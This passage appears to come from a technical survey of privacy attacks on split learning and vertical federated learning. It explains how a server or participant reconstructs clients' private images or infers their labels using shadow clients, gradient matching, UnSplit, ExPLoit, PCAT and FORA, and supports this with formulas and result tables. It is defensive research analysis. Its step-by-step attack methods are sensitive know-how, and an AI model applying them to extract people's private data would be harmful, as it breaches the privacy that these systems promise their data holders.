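In some ways, the real attack is harder than this example. The attacker knows the correct labels of its images but not the scores that the real client's features would produce. With the two-output server, a shadow client that doubles every number also doubles both scores, so the predicted class doesn't change. But the attacker would reconstruct (3, 1) as (1.5, 0.5). Having no null space therefore helps only if the attacker can match the scores themselves. Real server layers are also nonlinear. Many replace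 negative numbers with zero, which hides further differences between features.

The example also omits details that favour the attacker. A real shadow client can't rearrange its features freely, because its structure limits what it can compute. If the attacker in the example knew that the client could only rescale its inputs to (a·x₁, b·x₂), a correct sum for every input would require a = b = 1, and the swap would be impossible. This is probably why the attack worked so well at the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. That layer has 64 small filters with about 1,800 adjustable numbers in total, and a shadow client with the same structure can't differ much from the real one without losing accuracy. The first four layers together have about 260,000 adjustable numbers, which allow many more ways to classify correctly. The limits set by the structure would also explain why the attack did so much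 worse at the first layer when the attacker guessed the wrong structure.

The 2019 attack also doesn't compare the shadow client's features with those the server receives, which could reveal the swap. If x₁ is usually larger than x₂ in this kind of data, the received features will usually have a larger first number, while the swapped shadow client's features will usually have a larger second number. Later attacks do train the shadow client to match the received features.

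### Evidence from networks joined together

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested the same problem on full-sized networks for a different purpose. To find out whether two networks have learned similar features, researchers sometimes connect the first layers of one to the later layers of the other with a small trainable layer, leaving everything else fixed. If the combined network classifies well, they conclude that the features are similar.

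*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes two ways to train the connecting layer. Task loss matching trains the layer so that the combined network performs its task, which is how the query-free attacker trains its shadow client. Direct matching trains the layer to reproduce the features that the later layers normally receive. This requires both networks' features for the same images, which the query-free attacker doesn't have.

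Balogh and Jelasity trained ten copies of ResNet-18 and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then joined them at many layers. With task loss matching, most of the combined networks classified very well, even when the joined layers had quite different functions. But a detector trained to recognise normal features could usually distinguish the features this method produced from real ones, often perfectly. Direct matching produced normal features whenever the combined network worked well.

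They also joined networks to themselves at the same layer, where the ideal connecting layer leaves its input unchanged. Training started from this ideal layer, but task loss matching sometimes moved away from it and produced abnormal features. They then tried to identify each layer of a ResNet-18 by finding which layer of the same network it resembled most. Task loss matching picked the correct layer only 64% of the time, while direct matching always did.

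The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network, where task loss matching kept the features normal. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, in which the query-free attack succeeded at the first layer and failed at the fourth. The connecting layer in these experiments could only apply a linear transformation and a shift, so a shadow client with several layers has even more ways to match the loss with the wrong features. Balogh and Jelasity didn't try to reconstruct images, but *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* reports the same pattern in an attack where the shadow client reached a loss similar to the real client's without learning the same features.

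*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyzes models that score each class by a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for each class. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and the class weights leave no null space, their features are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. The condition on the weights requires more classes than features.

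The result no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero even though no linear transformation comes close to turning one model's features into the other's. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 99.9% has almost the same loss as one that gives it 99.999%, although the scores behind those probabilities are quite different. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between the features of some CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed about equally well.

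Their proof doesn't apply directly to the query-free attack, because it allows the two models to have different final weights, while the attacker has to use the server's real weights. But it is another reason not to treat a low loss as evidence that the features are right, even when the server has no null space.

### Deeper cuts and fully connected layers

He et al. also ran the query-free attack on LeNet-5, splitting the network after each layer in turn. The recovered digits generally got worse as the device ran more layers, with quality dropping sharply at the first fully connected layer. Convolutional features keep roughly the same layout as the image, while a fully connected layer mixes all its inputs and usually has fewer outputs than inputs. In a standard LeNet-5, the first fully connected layer reduces 400 numbers to 120.

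They therefore recommend that the device run at least one fully connected layer. These layers usually come last, so the device would also have to run all the convolutional layers, which takes a lot of computation. The journal version also tests a defence that needs less computation, in which the device sets some of its features to zero at random.

A deeper cut can hinder the attacker because the client discards more of the image and because the shadow client has more freedom to arrange its features wrongly. The LeNet-5 experiment doesn't separate these effects, but the CIFAR-10 results do. At the fourth layer, the attack failed because of the shadow client, since most of the image was still recoverable.

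*Ensembler* (Liu and Xiong, 2024) repeated the query-free attack on two more widely used networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The attacker knew the architecture and had images from the same distribution as the training set. It trained a decoder on the shadow client's features instead of searching for each image. Liu and Xiong judged the reconstructions by eye and found them unrecognisable when the device ran more than six layers of VGG-16, or more than the first of ResNet-18's four blocks.

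In their setup, the client could also keep the last few layers of the network, as in U-shaped split learning. The attacker then had to train shadow versions of both ends around the server's real layers. Keeping more of the last layers on the client gave no extra protection. Liu and Xiong warn against treating any of these depths as safe, since better decoders exist and other researchers have recovered faces and vehicles from networks split at deeper layers.

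Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that depth itself protects the image in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*. They trained inverse networks on features from the real client, so their results show how much of the image an attacker could recover without relying on a shadow client. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had about 10,000 images, a quarter of the number in the target's training set. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions. Liu and colleagues consider anything below 0.02 high quality.

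| Network | Where the device stops | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| IR-152, a residual network | block 40 | 0.018 |
| IR-152, a residual network | block 50 | 0.057 |
| VGG19 | depth 30 | 0.066 |
| VGG19 | depth 39 | 0.137 |

In IR-152, the reconstruction error stayed below 0.02 up to block 48, then rose sharply. A residual network adds each block's input to its output, so image details can survive through many layers. VGG19 has no such shortcuts and lost the details much earlier. Its error doubled between depths 30 and 39, but its features are the same size at both depths, so smaller features can't explain the increase.

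A six-layer vision transformer gave no protection at any depth. It divides the image into 256 patches and keeps a separate list of numbers for each patch in every layer, so even the last layer allowed accurate reconstruction.

Liu and colleagues argue that protection begins when the features stop describing the particular image and describe mainly its class. They measure this by how far the features of images in the same class are spread out:

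R² = (1/N) · Σ ‖zᵢ − μ‖²

where zᵢ is the feature vector of image i, μ is the average for its class and N is the number of images in the class. When R² is small, all cats have nearly the same features, and an attacker can tell that the image shows a cat but not which cat. In VGG19, this change happens in the middle of the convolutional layers, so a device doesn't need to run a fully connected layer to benefit from it. The device would hold only 2.5% of the network's parameters, compared with over 78% for the residual networks. Zhou and colleagues likewise caution that the depth of the cut is not a reliable guarantee of privacy.

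Resistance to the 2019 attack is therefore a poor reason for a device owner to consider a cut safe. The attack can fail because its shadow client is wrong, even though the features still contain a recoverable image. In that case, a better-trained shadow client would succeed.

### When the attacker doesn't know the data

He and colleagues concluded that a query-free attacker must know the distribution of the training data, so they advise model owners to train on data whose distribution the attacker doesn't know. They didn't test that conclusion on the query-free attack. Their evidence comes from the inverse network, whose score at the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.68 with similar images to 0.29 with random noise. At the first layer, noise worked as well as real images. The network is cut there before any nonlinear step, so the layer is a linear map that an attacker can learn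 from almost any inputs.

Related images can be a much better substitute than noise. Liu and colleagues attacked a network that recognises handwritten Japanese characters, using handwritten digits or a mixed set of characters as the attacker's data. Both gave accurate reconstructions at shallow cuts. At deeper cuts, the recovered characters began to resemble the attacker's own data, with shapes like "0" after training on digits and "D" after training on the mixed set. The mixed set was larger and gave better results overall, but the digits did better when both sets were the same size.

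Unlike that attacker, which used the real client's features, a query-free attacker needs labels. A photograph of a dog has no correct label in a network that recognises digits. He and colleagues' statement is therefore plausible for their own attack, which learns only from labels. Their advice is harder to follow, because a server that runs the later layers of a model will often know what the model is for. The journal version itself assumes that an attacker can collect faces to attack a face-recognition model, or medical records to attack a diagnostic one.

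## Split learning with no data or a few labelled examples

During split training, a server has more information than the cloud server in the 2019 attack. It repeatedly receives features for every training record, and it can save a copy of its own layers after each step. With this information, some attackers need only a few labelled examples, and one needs no data.

### Guessing the image and the client together

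Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, gave the server no images and no labels. It knows only the structure of the client's layers, which is realistic if the server's owner designed the network. The server creates a shadow client with that structure and random parameters, and starts from a guess at the image. When it receives features v from the real client, it alternates between two steps:

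1. It keeps the shadow client fixed and changes the guessed image x̃ to reduce the mean squared difference between f̃(x̃) and v, plus λ·TV(x̃), the smoothness term from the 2019 attack.
2. It keeps the guessed image fixed and changes the shadow client's parameters to reduce the same difference, without the smoothness term.

Changing the image and the parameters at the same time often gave poor results. Each image took one to five minutes on a personal computer. The attack never uses the server's own layers, so only the received features link the shadow client to the real one.

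That leaves the server with many wrong answers that fit perfectly. Suppose the client multiplies a pixel's brightness by 2, so a pixel of 0.9 becomes a feature of 1.8. The server could explain 1.8 by a brightness of 0.45 and a multiplier of 4, or by a brightness of 0.1, a multiplier of −2 and an added constant of 2. Applied to every pixel, the first explanation gives a faded copy of the image and the second gives its negative. A convolutional layer allows both errors, except perhaps near the borders. The smoothness term can't rule out the negative, which is exactly as smooth as the original, and it favours the faded copy. With colour images, the shadow client can also compensate for consistent colour changes, such as swapping red and blue.

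Digits usually remain recognisable despite these errors. A 7 is still legible when faded, and digits consist of flat areas with sharp edges, which the smoothness term favours. Photographs depend more on colour, which the shadow client can distort, and on fine texture, which the smoothness term removes. As in the 2019 attack, each extra layer on the client also makes errors in the shadow client more likely.

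The table shows the mean squared error of the recovered images and how accurately the shadow client classified new images when joined to the server's real layers.

| Layers on the client | Digits, image error | Digits, accuracy | CIFAR-10, image error | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 97% | 0.051 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.076 | 96% | 0.065 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.065 | 94% | 0.084 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.124 | 76% | 0.096 | 44% |
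| 6 | 0.098 | 63% | 0.089 | 19% |
| Real client | – | 98% | – | 71% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey image of average brightness would have an error of about 0.095 on digits and 0.06 on CIFAR-10. The attack had a lower error than the grey image on digits when the client had up to three layers, but on CIFAR-10 only when it had one. This comparison may understate the attack's success, because a faded image can have a large error and still show the right shapes. *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026) reports that a similar attack recovered clear shapes and textures from the unprotected features of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The 97% accuracy on digits shows that the search usually avoided the negative, since a shadow client with reversed parameters would have misclassified new digits.

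Erdoğan and colleagues found that their attack, UnSplit, recovered images better than the query-free attack from 2019. But they gave the 2019 attack no data either, and it needs labelled images to train its shadow client. A more informative comparison is with an attacker who can query the client and train an inverse network on the resulting pairs of images and features. When the client had one layer, that attacker matched UnSplit with only 12 queries on digits and 42 on CIFAR-10.

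UnSplit also includes an attack on labels, for cases where the client keeps the last layer to hide them. With the usual loss, the gradient for each class score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first is correct, the gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the correct class has a negative gradient. A shadow last layer with random parameters predicts different probabilities but produces the same pattern of signs, so the server can try each label in turn and keep the one whose gradient is closest to the gradient it received. This identified every label correctly, but it depends on the client keeping only one layer. With two, the gradient first passes through parameters that the server doesn't know, which scrambles the pattern.

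### Replaying training to find the labels

In *ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2023), the client tries to infer labels held by the other party, which runs several layers of the network. For example, an advertising company knows the attributes of the people who click on an advert, and a shop knows which of them bought the product. The advertiser runs the first layers of a network that predicts purchases, and the shop runs the rest and computes the loss. For every record, the advertiser knows the features it sent and the gradient it got back.

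The advertiser saves these pairs during ordinary training. Afterwards, it creates a surrogate of the shop's layers with random parameters, and a surrogate label for each record, which is a list of probabilities that the attack can adjust. It runs the saved features through the surrogate model and calculates the gradient that the surrogate would have sent back. It then adjusts both the model and the labels to minimise the average of

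‖r − r′‖ + λ₁·H(y′, p′) / H(P) + λ₂·KL(P‖P′)

where r is the gradient that the shop really sent and r′ is the surrogate's. The middle term is the cross-entropy between the surrogate label y′ and the surrogate model's prediction p′, divided by a constant that depends on the number and sizes of the classes. It pushes each label towards a single class and makes the model agree with it. The last term measures how far the mix of surrogate labels, P′, is from the true mix of classes, P, which the attacker must know or estimate. An advertiser can look up typical purchase rates, for instance.

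The attacker repeats this with up to 500 settings of the weights and learning rates. It has no true labels to check the results against, so it keeps the labels from the run whose gradients match best.

The table gives the share of training labels the attacker recovered after ten passes through the data, or five for the Criteo advertising data. The last column gives the share recovered when the attacker only matched gradients and left out the other two terms.

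| Dataset | Classes | Full attack | Gradient matching only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 99.8% | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.4% | 20.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 80.6% | 8.9% |
| Criteo (purchases) | 2 | 99.7% | 97.8% |

About 90% of the people in the Criteo data bought nothing, so the baseline is about 90%. On three of the image datasets, a surrogate could match the gradients fairly well with the wrong labels, so the attack needed the extra terms to find the right ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi don't explain why CIFAR-10 didn't need these terms when the simpler clothing images did. They also re-tested UnSplit's label attack on CIFAR-10, where it was right 11% of the time, about as often as guessing.

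These scores measure how well the attack sorts records into groups, but the attacker must still work out which class each group represents. If the classes differ in size, the attacker can do this by counting the records in each group. Otherwise, it needs one labelled example of each class, which means 100 labelled images for CIFAR-100.

The attack also gets weaker when the real model is changing quickly. The surrogate is a single fixed model, while the shop's layers change throughout training, most of all at the start. On CIFAR-100, the attack recovered 31% of labels from gradients in the first pass through the data and 94% from those in the tenth. It recovered only 66% when the shop held more layers, including convolutional ones that the surrogate lacked.

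### A shadow client that trains alongside the real one

Unlike the advertiser, a server that attacks its client can see the model that keeps changing, because the layers are its own. In *PCAT*, Gao and Zhang (2023) use these changes to help the attacker. Their server doesn't know the structure of the client's layers, but it trains a shadow client, or pseudo-client, on a small set of labelled examples for the same task.

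The simpler version trains the shadow client as in the 2019 attack, once the real training has ended. In the full version, the server trains the shadow client during the real training:

1. The client sends features and labels for a batch of records, as usual.
2. The server picks examples of its own with the same labels. It runs them through the shadow client and then through the current version of its own layers.
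3. It computes the loss on these examples and uses it to update only the shadow client.
4. It completes the ordinary training step with the client's features, and sends back the ordinary gradient.

The server's layers learn only from the client's data, so the client can't tell that an attack is taking place.

Gao and Zhang compared both versions with a network that the attacker trained on its own examples, without using the server's layers. In these tests, the client held the first two layers, or the first two blocks of layers in the larger networks.

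| Dataset and network | Attacker's examples (share of private set) | Trained alone | Shadow client, after training | Shadow client, during training | Victim's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 50 (0.09%) | 63% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 2,500 (5.6%) | 74% | 86% | 89% | 93% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNet | 2,000 (2.2%) | 14% | 70% | 73% | about 80% |

Most of the improvement came from the server's final layers, which had learned from all the client's data. Following these layers through training added another four or five percentage points. With only ten example digits, one of each, it added nearly eight, raising accuracy from 83% to 91%.

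### Why earlier versions of the server help

In the previous section's example, the server added the client's two numbers, so its output stayed the same when a shadow client swapped them. If the server had computed z₁ + 2z₂ earlier in training, the real features for the input (3, 1) would have given 3 + 2 = 5, and the swapped ones 1 + 6 = 7. The earlier version would therefore reveal the swap, as a second output would. Each version of the server has its own null space, and a shadow client that works with several versions can only make errors that lie in all of their null spaces.

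Real training doesn't combine the server's versions so neatly, because the shadow client has to fit each version only while it lasts, and the real client's features change as well. Gao and Zhang suggest more loosely that the changing server guides the shadow client along the real client's path. Their measurements support this, since the shadow client's features ended up closer to the real ones when it trained during the real run.

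Another likely reason is that the dataset is small. With a fixed server, a shadow client can soon classify ten images correctly, and the loss then provides little further training signal. If the server keeps changing, the client continues to make new errors on the same images and can learn from them.

The earliest versions of the server's layers are less useful because they have hardly learned anything yet. In the test with ten digits, skipping the first 100 batches raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1%. Gao and Zhang advise starting when the real network's accuracy begins to rise. Matching the labels in step 2 also helped. On CIFAR-10, the shadow client's accuracy ended 6.0 points below the victim's with matching, compared with 9.1 points without it.

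### How many examples the server needs

Gao and Zhang describe the attacker's dataset as about 0.1% to 5% of the size of the private one. The table shows how accuracy depends on that share. The private sets contained 54,000 digits, 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 90,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs. The client again held two layers or blocks.

| Dataset | Attacker's examples | Share of private set | Accuracy |
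|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 0.02% | 91% |
| Digits | 250 | 0.46% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.22% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1.1% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 5.6% | 89% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.22% | 45% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,000 | 5.6% | 77% |

The smallest amounts of data in this range are enough only for digits. On photographs, an attacker with 0.2% of the data was wrong more than half the time, and it took several thousand images to come close to the victim's accuracy. Small differences between these results are weak evidence, because results varied between tests. With one block on the client, the attack on CIFAR-10 reached 91.1% accuracy with 500 images in one test and 86.5% with 1,000 in another.

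*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) argues that PCAT depends too heavily on part of the victim's private data, which split learning is supposed to keep from the server. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same data only as a small auxiliary dataset.

The method doesn't require private data. Gao and Zhang assume that the server collects examples for the same task from public sources, and they define one experimental setting in which the server's data don't overlap with the victim's. But the objection does apply to most of their results, including every figure in the two tables above, because they took the server's examples from the victim's own training set.

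Gao and Zhang also tested the attack with images that the victim didn't have. With 100 such digits (0.19% of the size of the private set), the shadow client reached 98.0% accuracy, slightly more than with 250 of the victim's own. With 200 such CIFAR-10 images (0.44%) and one block on the client, it reached 82.8%, about ten points below the victim's model. These images came from the same collection as the victim's, which is the easiest kind of public data to use. When they replaced half or all of the attacker's images with ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, the attack became weaker as the images became less like the victim's.

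The attacker doesn't need examples of every class. A shadow client trained without images of the digit 3 still led to the right answer for 95% of 3s, compared with 79% when it was trained after the real run. For deer in CIFAR-10, the figures were 70% and 52%. This works because the first layers detect edges and shapes that many classes share, and the server's layers have already learned to recognise the missing class.

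Guessing the wrong structure for the client did little harm as long as the guess wasn't too simple. With 50 digits, a shadow client with one layer fewer than the real client reached 74%, while one with an extra layer reached 97%, the same as one with the right structure. An attacker in doubt should therefore choose the larger network. Accuracy fell gradually as the client's part of the network got deeper, from 79% with one block to 69% with four on Tiny ImageNet.

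### From a working shadow client to images and labels

If accuracy is high, the server can use the network without the client and keep any income from it. To recover the client's images, the server needs a shadow client whose features match the real client's. Gao and Zhang train a decoder on the shadow client's features, apply it to the real client's features to get a rough image, and refine that image with a pixel search like the one in the 2019 attack. The rough image is a much better starting point for the search than a plain grey image.

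The recovered images were clearer than UnSplit's and included recognisable images of classes the attacker had no examples of, but the evidence is mostly pictures and SSIM curves. The shadow client's accuracy is a poor guide to reconstruction quality. When the client added random noise to its features on Tiny ImageNet, that accuracy rose from 74.5% to 79.5%, while the reported reconstruction error (mean squared error) rose from 0.036 to 0.369.

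In U-shaped split learning, the server trains shadow versions of both ends of the network. To infer a private label, it runs the client's real features through its own layers and then the shadow last layers. This gave the right label 89% of the time with 250 CIFAR-10 images (0.56% of the private set), but only 19% of the time with 100. Replacing the client altogether is harder. With the same 250 images, the two shadow ends classified new photographs with only 65% accuracy, because the server had to use features from the shadow first layers instead of the real ones.

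### Completing half a model in vertical federated learning

Vertical federated learning is split learning with several clients that hold different information about the same people. In the federated learning described so far, each participant instead holds the same kinds of information about different people. For example, one hospital might have CT scans of a group of patients and know who has lung cancer, while another has MRI scans of the same patients. Each hospital runs its own first layers, called a bottom model. The hospital with the diagnoses combines the features from both bottom models in a top model, computes the loss and sends each participant the gradient for its features.

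The participant without labels ends up with a bottom model that training has shaped to predict them. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, show how it can complete the model:

1. The attacker follows the protocol until training ends.
2. It adds a few layers with random parameters to its bottom model, to take the place of the top model.
3. It trains the combined network on a few records whose labels it knows and on its many unlabelled records. For the unlabelled ones, it uses the network's own guesses as provisional labels.
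4. It runs any record through the completed network and reads off the label.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy the few labels it needs from its own employees. In the main test, two participants each held half of every CIFAR-10 photograph, and the training set contained 50,000 photographs. The last column shows the results for an attacker who used the same labels and method but started with an untrained bottom model.

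| Labels the attacker knows (share of training set) | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Untrained bottom model, training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.02%) | 66% | 52% | 12% |
| 20 (0.04%) | 71% | 55% | 12% |
| 40 (0.08%) | 80% | 63% | 17% |
| 120 (0.24%) | 84% | 63% | 19% |
| 320 (0.64%) | 85% | 64% | 33% |

With one label per class, the attacker inferred two thirds of the private labels, and labels beyond about 40 helped little. It did much better on the federation's training records than on new ones, which suggests that its bottom model had retained some information about the labels of individual training photographs, as well as learning what the classes look like.

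The last column probably exaggerates how much the attacker gained from the federation. Fu and colleagues did not train on flipped and cropped copies of each image, a common practice that helps most when labels are scarce. They also did not test an attacker who starts from a network already trained on public photographs.

The attack also worked on other kinds of data. On images of breast tissue, 70 labels out of 69,181 (0.1%) gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.76, compared with 0.83 for the complete federated model. With many classes, the attack was much less accurate. On CIFAR-100, Fu and colleagues report 63% accuracy with 400 labels, counting a guess as correct if the true class was among the attacker's top five. Kariyappa and Qureshi re-tested the attack with the same number of labels and report 15%, compared with 94% for their own attack, though they trained the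 network for only ten rounds.

A participant that departs from normal training can improve its attack by updating its bottom model more aggressively than the others. The top model then relies more on that participant's features. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's accuracy on the training records from 80% to 85% and lowered the federated model's accuracy by about one point. In a simpler system without a top model, where the server adds up the participants' class scores, the attacker needs no labels. It receives the gradient for each score, and the negative one identifies the correct class, as in UnSplit. Fu and colleagues recovered every training label this way on all six of their datasets.

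In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a bottom model mainly learns to describe its inputs, disputing the idea that it learns the labels. In their view, the attack works because photographs of the same class already look alike. They tested this by giving the records new labels that no longer followed these similarities, and the attacks became much weaker or failed completely.

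Their experiment is more persuasive than their proof, which concludes that each layer contains more information about the labels than the one before. The proof treats the labels as if the network's last layer produced them, but the private labels exist before training, and a layer can't contain more information about them than the layer it was computed from. A later layer can only make that information easier to use. The gap between training and new records in the results from Fu and colleagues also suggests that bottom models retain some information about particular labels.

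Both studies imply that the attacker's own features must help predict the label. On advertising data, Fu and colleagues found that an attacker with an eighth of the features could infer almost nothing by model completion, but one with more than about a third was right over 65% of the time.

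## Matching the client's features with public data

PCAT needs labelled examples of the client's task, and UnSplit needs the structure of the client's layers. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues propose FORA (feature-oriented reconstruction attack), which needs neither. The server has only unlabelled public images of the same kind as the client's, such as faces from another collection, and doesn't have to know what the model is for.

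FORA is based on the observation that two clients can do the same task with different features. Xu and colleagues trained three networks to detect smiles, changing only the random starting point, and found visible differences in which parts of a face each network's intermediate features responded to. A shadow client therefore has to imitate one particular client, and the server's best evidence of how that client works is the features it receives during training.

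### How the attack works

1. The client sends features for a batch of private images. The server completes the ordinary training step and returns the ordinary gradient.
2. The server runs a batch of public images through its shadow client, which the paper calls a substitute client.
3. It trains a discriminator to tell the two sets of features apart, then adjusts the shadow client to make them harder to tell apart.
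4. When training ends, the server trains a decoder to turn the shadow client's features back into the public images. It then applies this decoder to features it saved from the real client at the end of training.

The discriminator works as in a GAN, except that it judges features instead of images. Let f be the real client, f̃ the shadow client, x a private image and a a public one. D(z) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that features z came from the real client. Training adjusts the discriminator to minimise

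log(1 − D(f(x))) + log D(f̃(a))

and the shadow client to minimise

log(1 − D(f̃(a)))

with both losses averaged over the batch. If the discriminator gives the real features a probability of 0.9 and the shadow features 0.2, its loss is log 0.1 + log 0.2 ≈ −3.9. If it can't tell them apart and gives both 0.5, its loss rises to about −1.4, while the shadow client's loss falls from −0.2 to −0.7.

The shadow client also minimises a kernel distance between the two sets of features, the maximum mean discrepancy. A kernel k(u, v) measures how similar two feature vectors are. A common choice is

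k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2s²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to zero for vectors much further apart than the width s. The squared distance between the two sets is

mean k(u, u′) + mean k(v, v′) − 2 · mean k(u, v)

where u and u′ are features from the shadow client and v and v′ are features from the real one. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose each feature vector is a single number, every real feature is 0, every shadow feature is 2, and s is 1. The result is 1 + 1 − 2e⁻² ≈ 1.73. Moving the shadow features to 1 reduces it to 0.79, so training pushes them toward the real features. But if they start at 10, moving them to 9 leaves the result at almost exactly 2, and the shadow client gets no useful signal. With a kernel width of 10, the same move would noticeably reduce the result. FORA uses a weighted average of several kernels, which avoids this problem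 if their widths differ enough.

Neither loss uses labels or the server's layers, so the attack works the same way when the client keeps the labels and the final layers of the network.

### What matching distributions leaves open

The server never sees what the real client would output for a public image, so it can compare only whole collections of features. In the earlier example, where the shadow client swaps the numbers x₁ and x₂, this comparison reveals the swap if x₁ is usually larger than x₂, because swapping them then changes the features' distribution. If the two numbers are independent and have the same distribution, the swapped features pass both tests, and the server still reconstructs (3, 1) as (1, 3).

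*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same problem affects any method that learns a mapping by matching distributions. If a transformation rearranges the data but leaves its distribution unchanged, the method can't detect it. For a bell curve with mean μ, one such transformation is reflection about the mean, which turns x into 2μ − x. In one of the paper's examples, methods that matched only distributions were supposed to rotate handwritten digits but turned a 7 into a different digit.

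Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single matched pair can determine the mapping if each input number affects only some of the outputs, in a distinctive pattern. The server in FORA has no such pair, but it might obtain one if it knew a single image in the client's data and could identify the features that came from it.

The structure of the shadow client rules out some mappings that match the distribution of the client's features but not the features themselves. A large collection of photographs looks much the same if every photograph is flipped left to right, so matching distributions can't exclude a shadow client that flips its images. But a few convolutional layers can't flip an image, because each of their features depends only on nearby pixels. With more layers, each feature depends on a larger area, and the shadow client has more ways to match the distribution without matching the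 client's features.

### Results at different depths

Xu and colleagues compared FORA with UnSplit and PCAT on two tasks. One client trained a MobileNet to classify the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. The other trained a ResNet-18 to detect smiles in 162,770 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. For FORA, the server had 5,000 public photographs (10% of the size of the private set) in the first task and 10,000 public faces (6%) in the second. For PCAT, it had labelled images from the private sets, 5% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of CelebA. The table gives the SSIM of the recovered images.

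| Cut after | CIFAR-10, UnSplit | CIFAR-10, PCAT | CIFAR-10, FORA | Faces, UnSplit | Faces, PCAT | Faces, FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Layer 3 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Layer 4 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

FORA did best at every depth except layer 4 on CIFAR-10, although it had no private images. It had twice as many images as PCAT on CIFAR-10, but fewer on the faces. Its shadow client's features were also closer to the real client's, as measured by cosine similarity, where 1 means the features point in the same direction. At layer 2 on CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.81, compared with 0.59 for PCAT and 0.20 for UnSplit. This supports the idea that a shadow client trained on labels learns features that suit the server's layers but may differ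 from the client's.

Similar features don't guarantee a good image, though. On the faces, FORA's similarity at layer 2 was almost as high, at 0.78, but the SSIM was only 0.48.

FORA failed at layer 4 on CIFAR-10, with an SSIM of 0.03 and a PSNR of 10.5 dB, lower than a plain grey image would score. Xu and colleagues call this result an anomaly and don't explain it. To find the cause, they would have needed a decoder trained on the real client's features at the same depth. If that decoder had succeeded, the problem would have been the shadow client, as in the 2019 query-free attack. Otherwise, the features may not have kept enough information to reconstruct the image.

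*LightSplit* reports this kind of comparison at a shallower cut, where the features are the same size as those at layer 2. It compares results from FORA's published code, run on CIFAR-10, with those from a decoder trained on the victim's own images and features. It scores both with SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS. LPIPS compares images using the features of a trained network and is lower for closer images.

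| Decoder trained on | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow client's features (FORA) | −0.42 | 7.2 dB | 0.467 |
| Real client's features | 0.94 | 28.0 dB | 0.083 |

Although the features contained nearly everything needed to recover the image, FORA scored far worse than in the original experiments. *LightSplit* attributes the strange SSIM and PSNR scores to a mismatch between the shadow client and the real one, and to a colour drift that raised the average pixel value from about 115 to 130. But the drift is too small to explain these scores, because a perfect copy that was 15 levels too bright would have a PSNR of about 25 dB.

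More likely, the decoder produced something close to a photographic negative. A negative SSIM means the recovered image tends to be dark where the original is bright, and a true negative of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph would have a PSNR of about 6 dB. This would be the mirror-image error that Shrestha and colleagues describe, which convolutional layers easily allow, as they do in UnSplit.

In three further runs that fit this explanation, the client used a small trained layer to compress its features to an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of their size before sending them. FORA's SSIM was 0.61, −0.37 and 0.58, respectively. More compression should leave less to recover, so the −0.37 probably reflects chance in how the shadow client trained. A negative image also protects the client much less than its score suggests, since an attacker who recognises it can invert it.

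### How close the public images must be

Xu and colleagues tested smaller sets of public images at layer 2. Halving the number made almost no difference. With a fifth of the images, quality fell slightly, but the outlines and most details remained. At that size, the server had 1,000 photographs for CIFAR-10 (2% of the size of the private set) and 2,000 faces for CelebA (1.2%).

They also varied the source of the server's images. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Removing the overlap with CIFAR-10 left images of those classes from a different source. For faces, they used FFHQ, a collection with a wide range of ages, ethnicities and backgrounds. The table compares these with images from the CIFAR-10 and CelebA test sets, which come from the same sources as the private images. In every case, the server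 had 5,000 photographs or 10,000 faces.

| Private images | Server's public images | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
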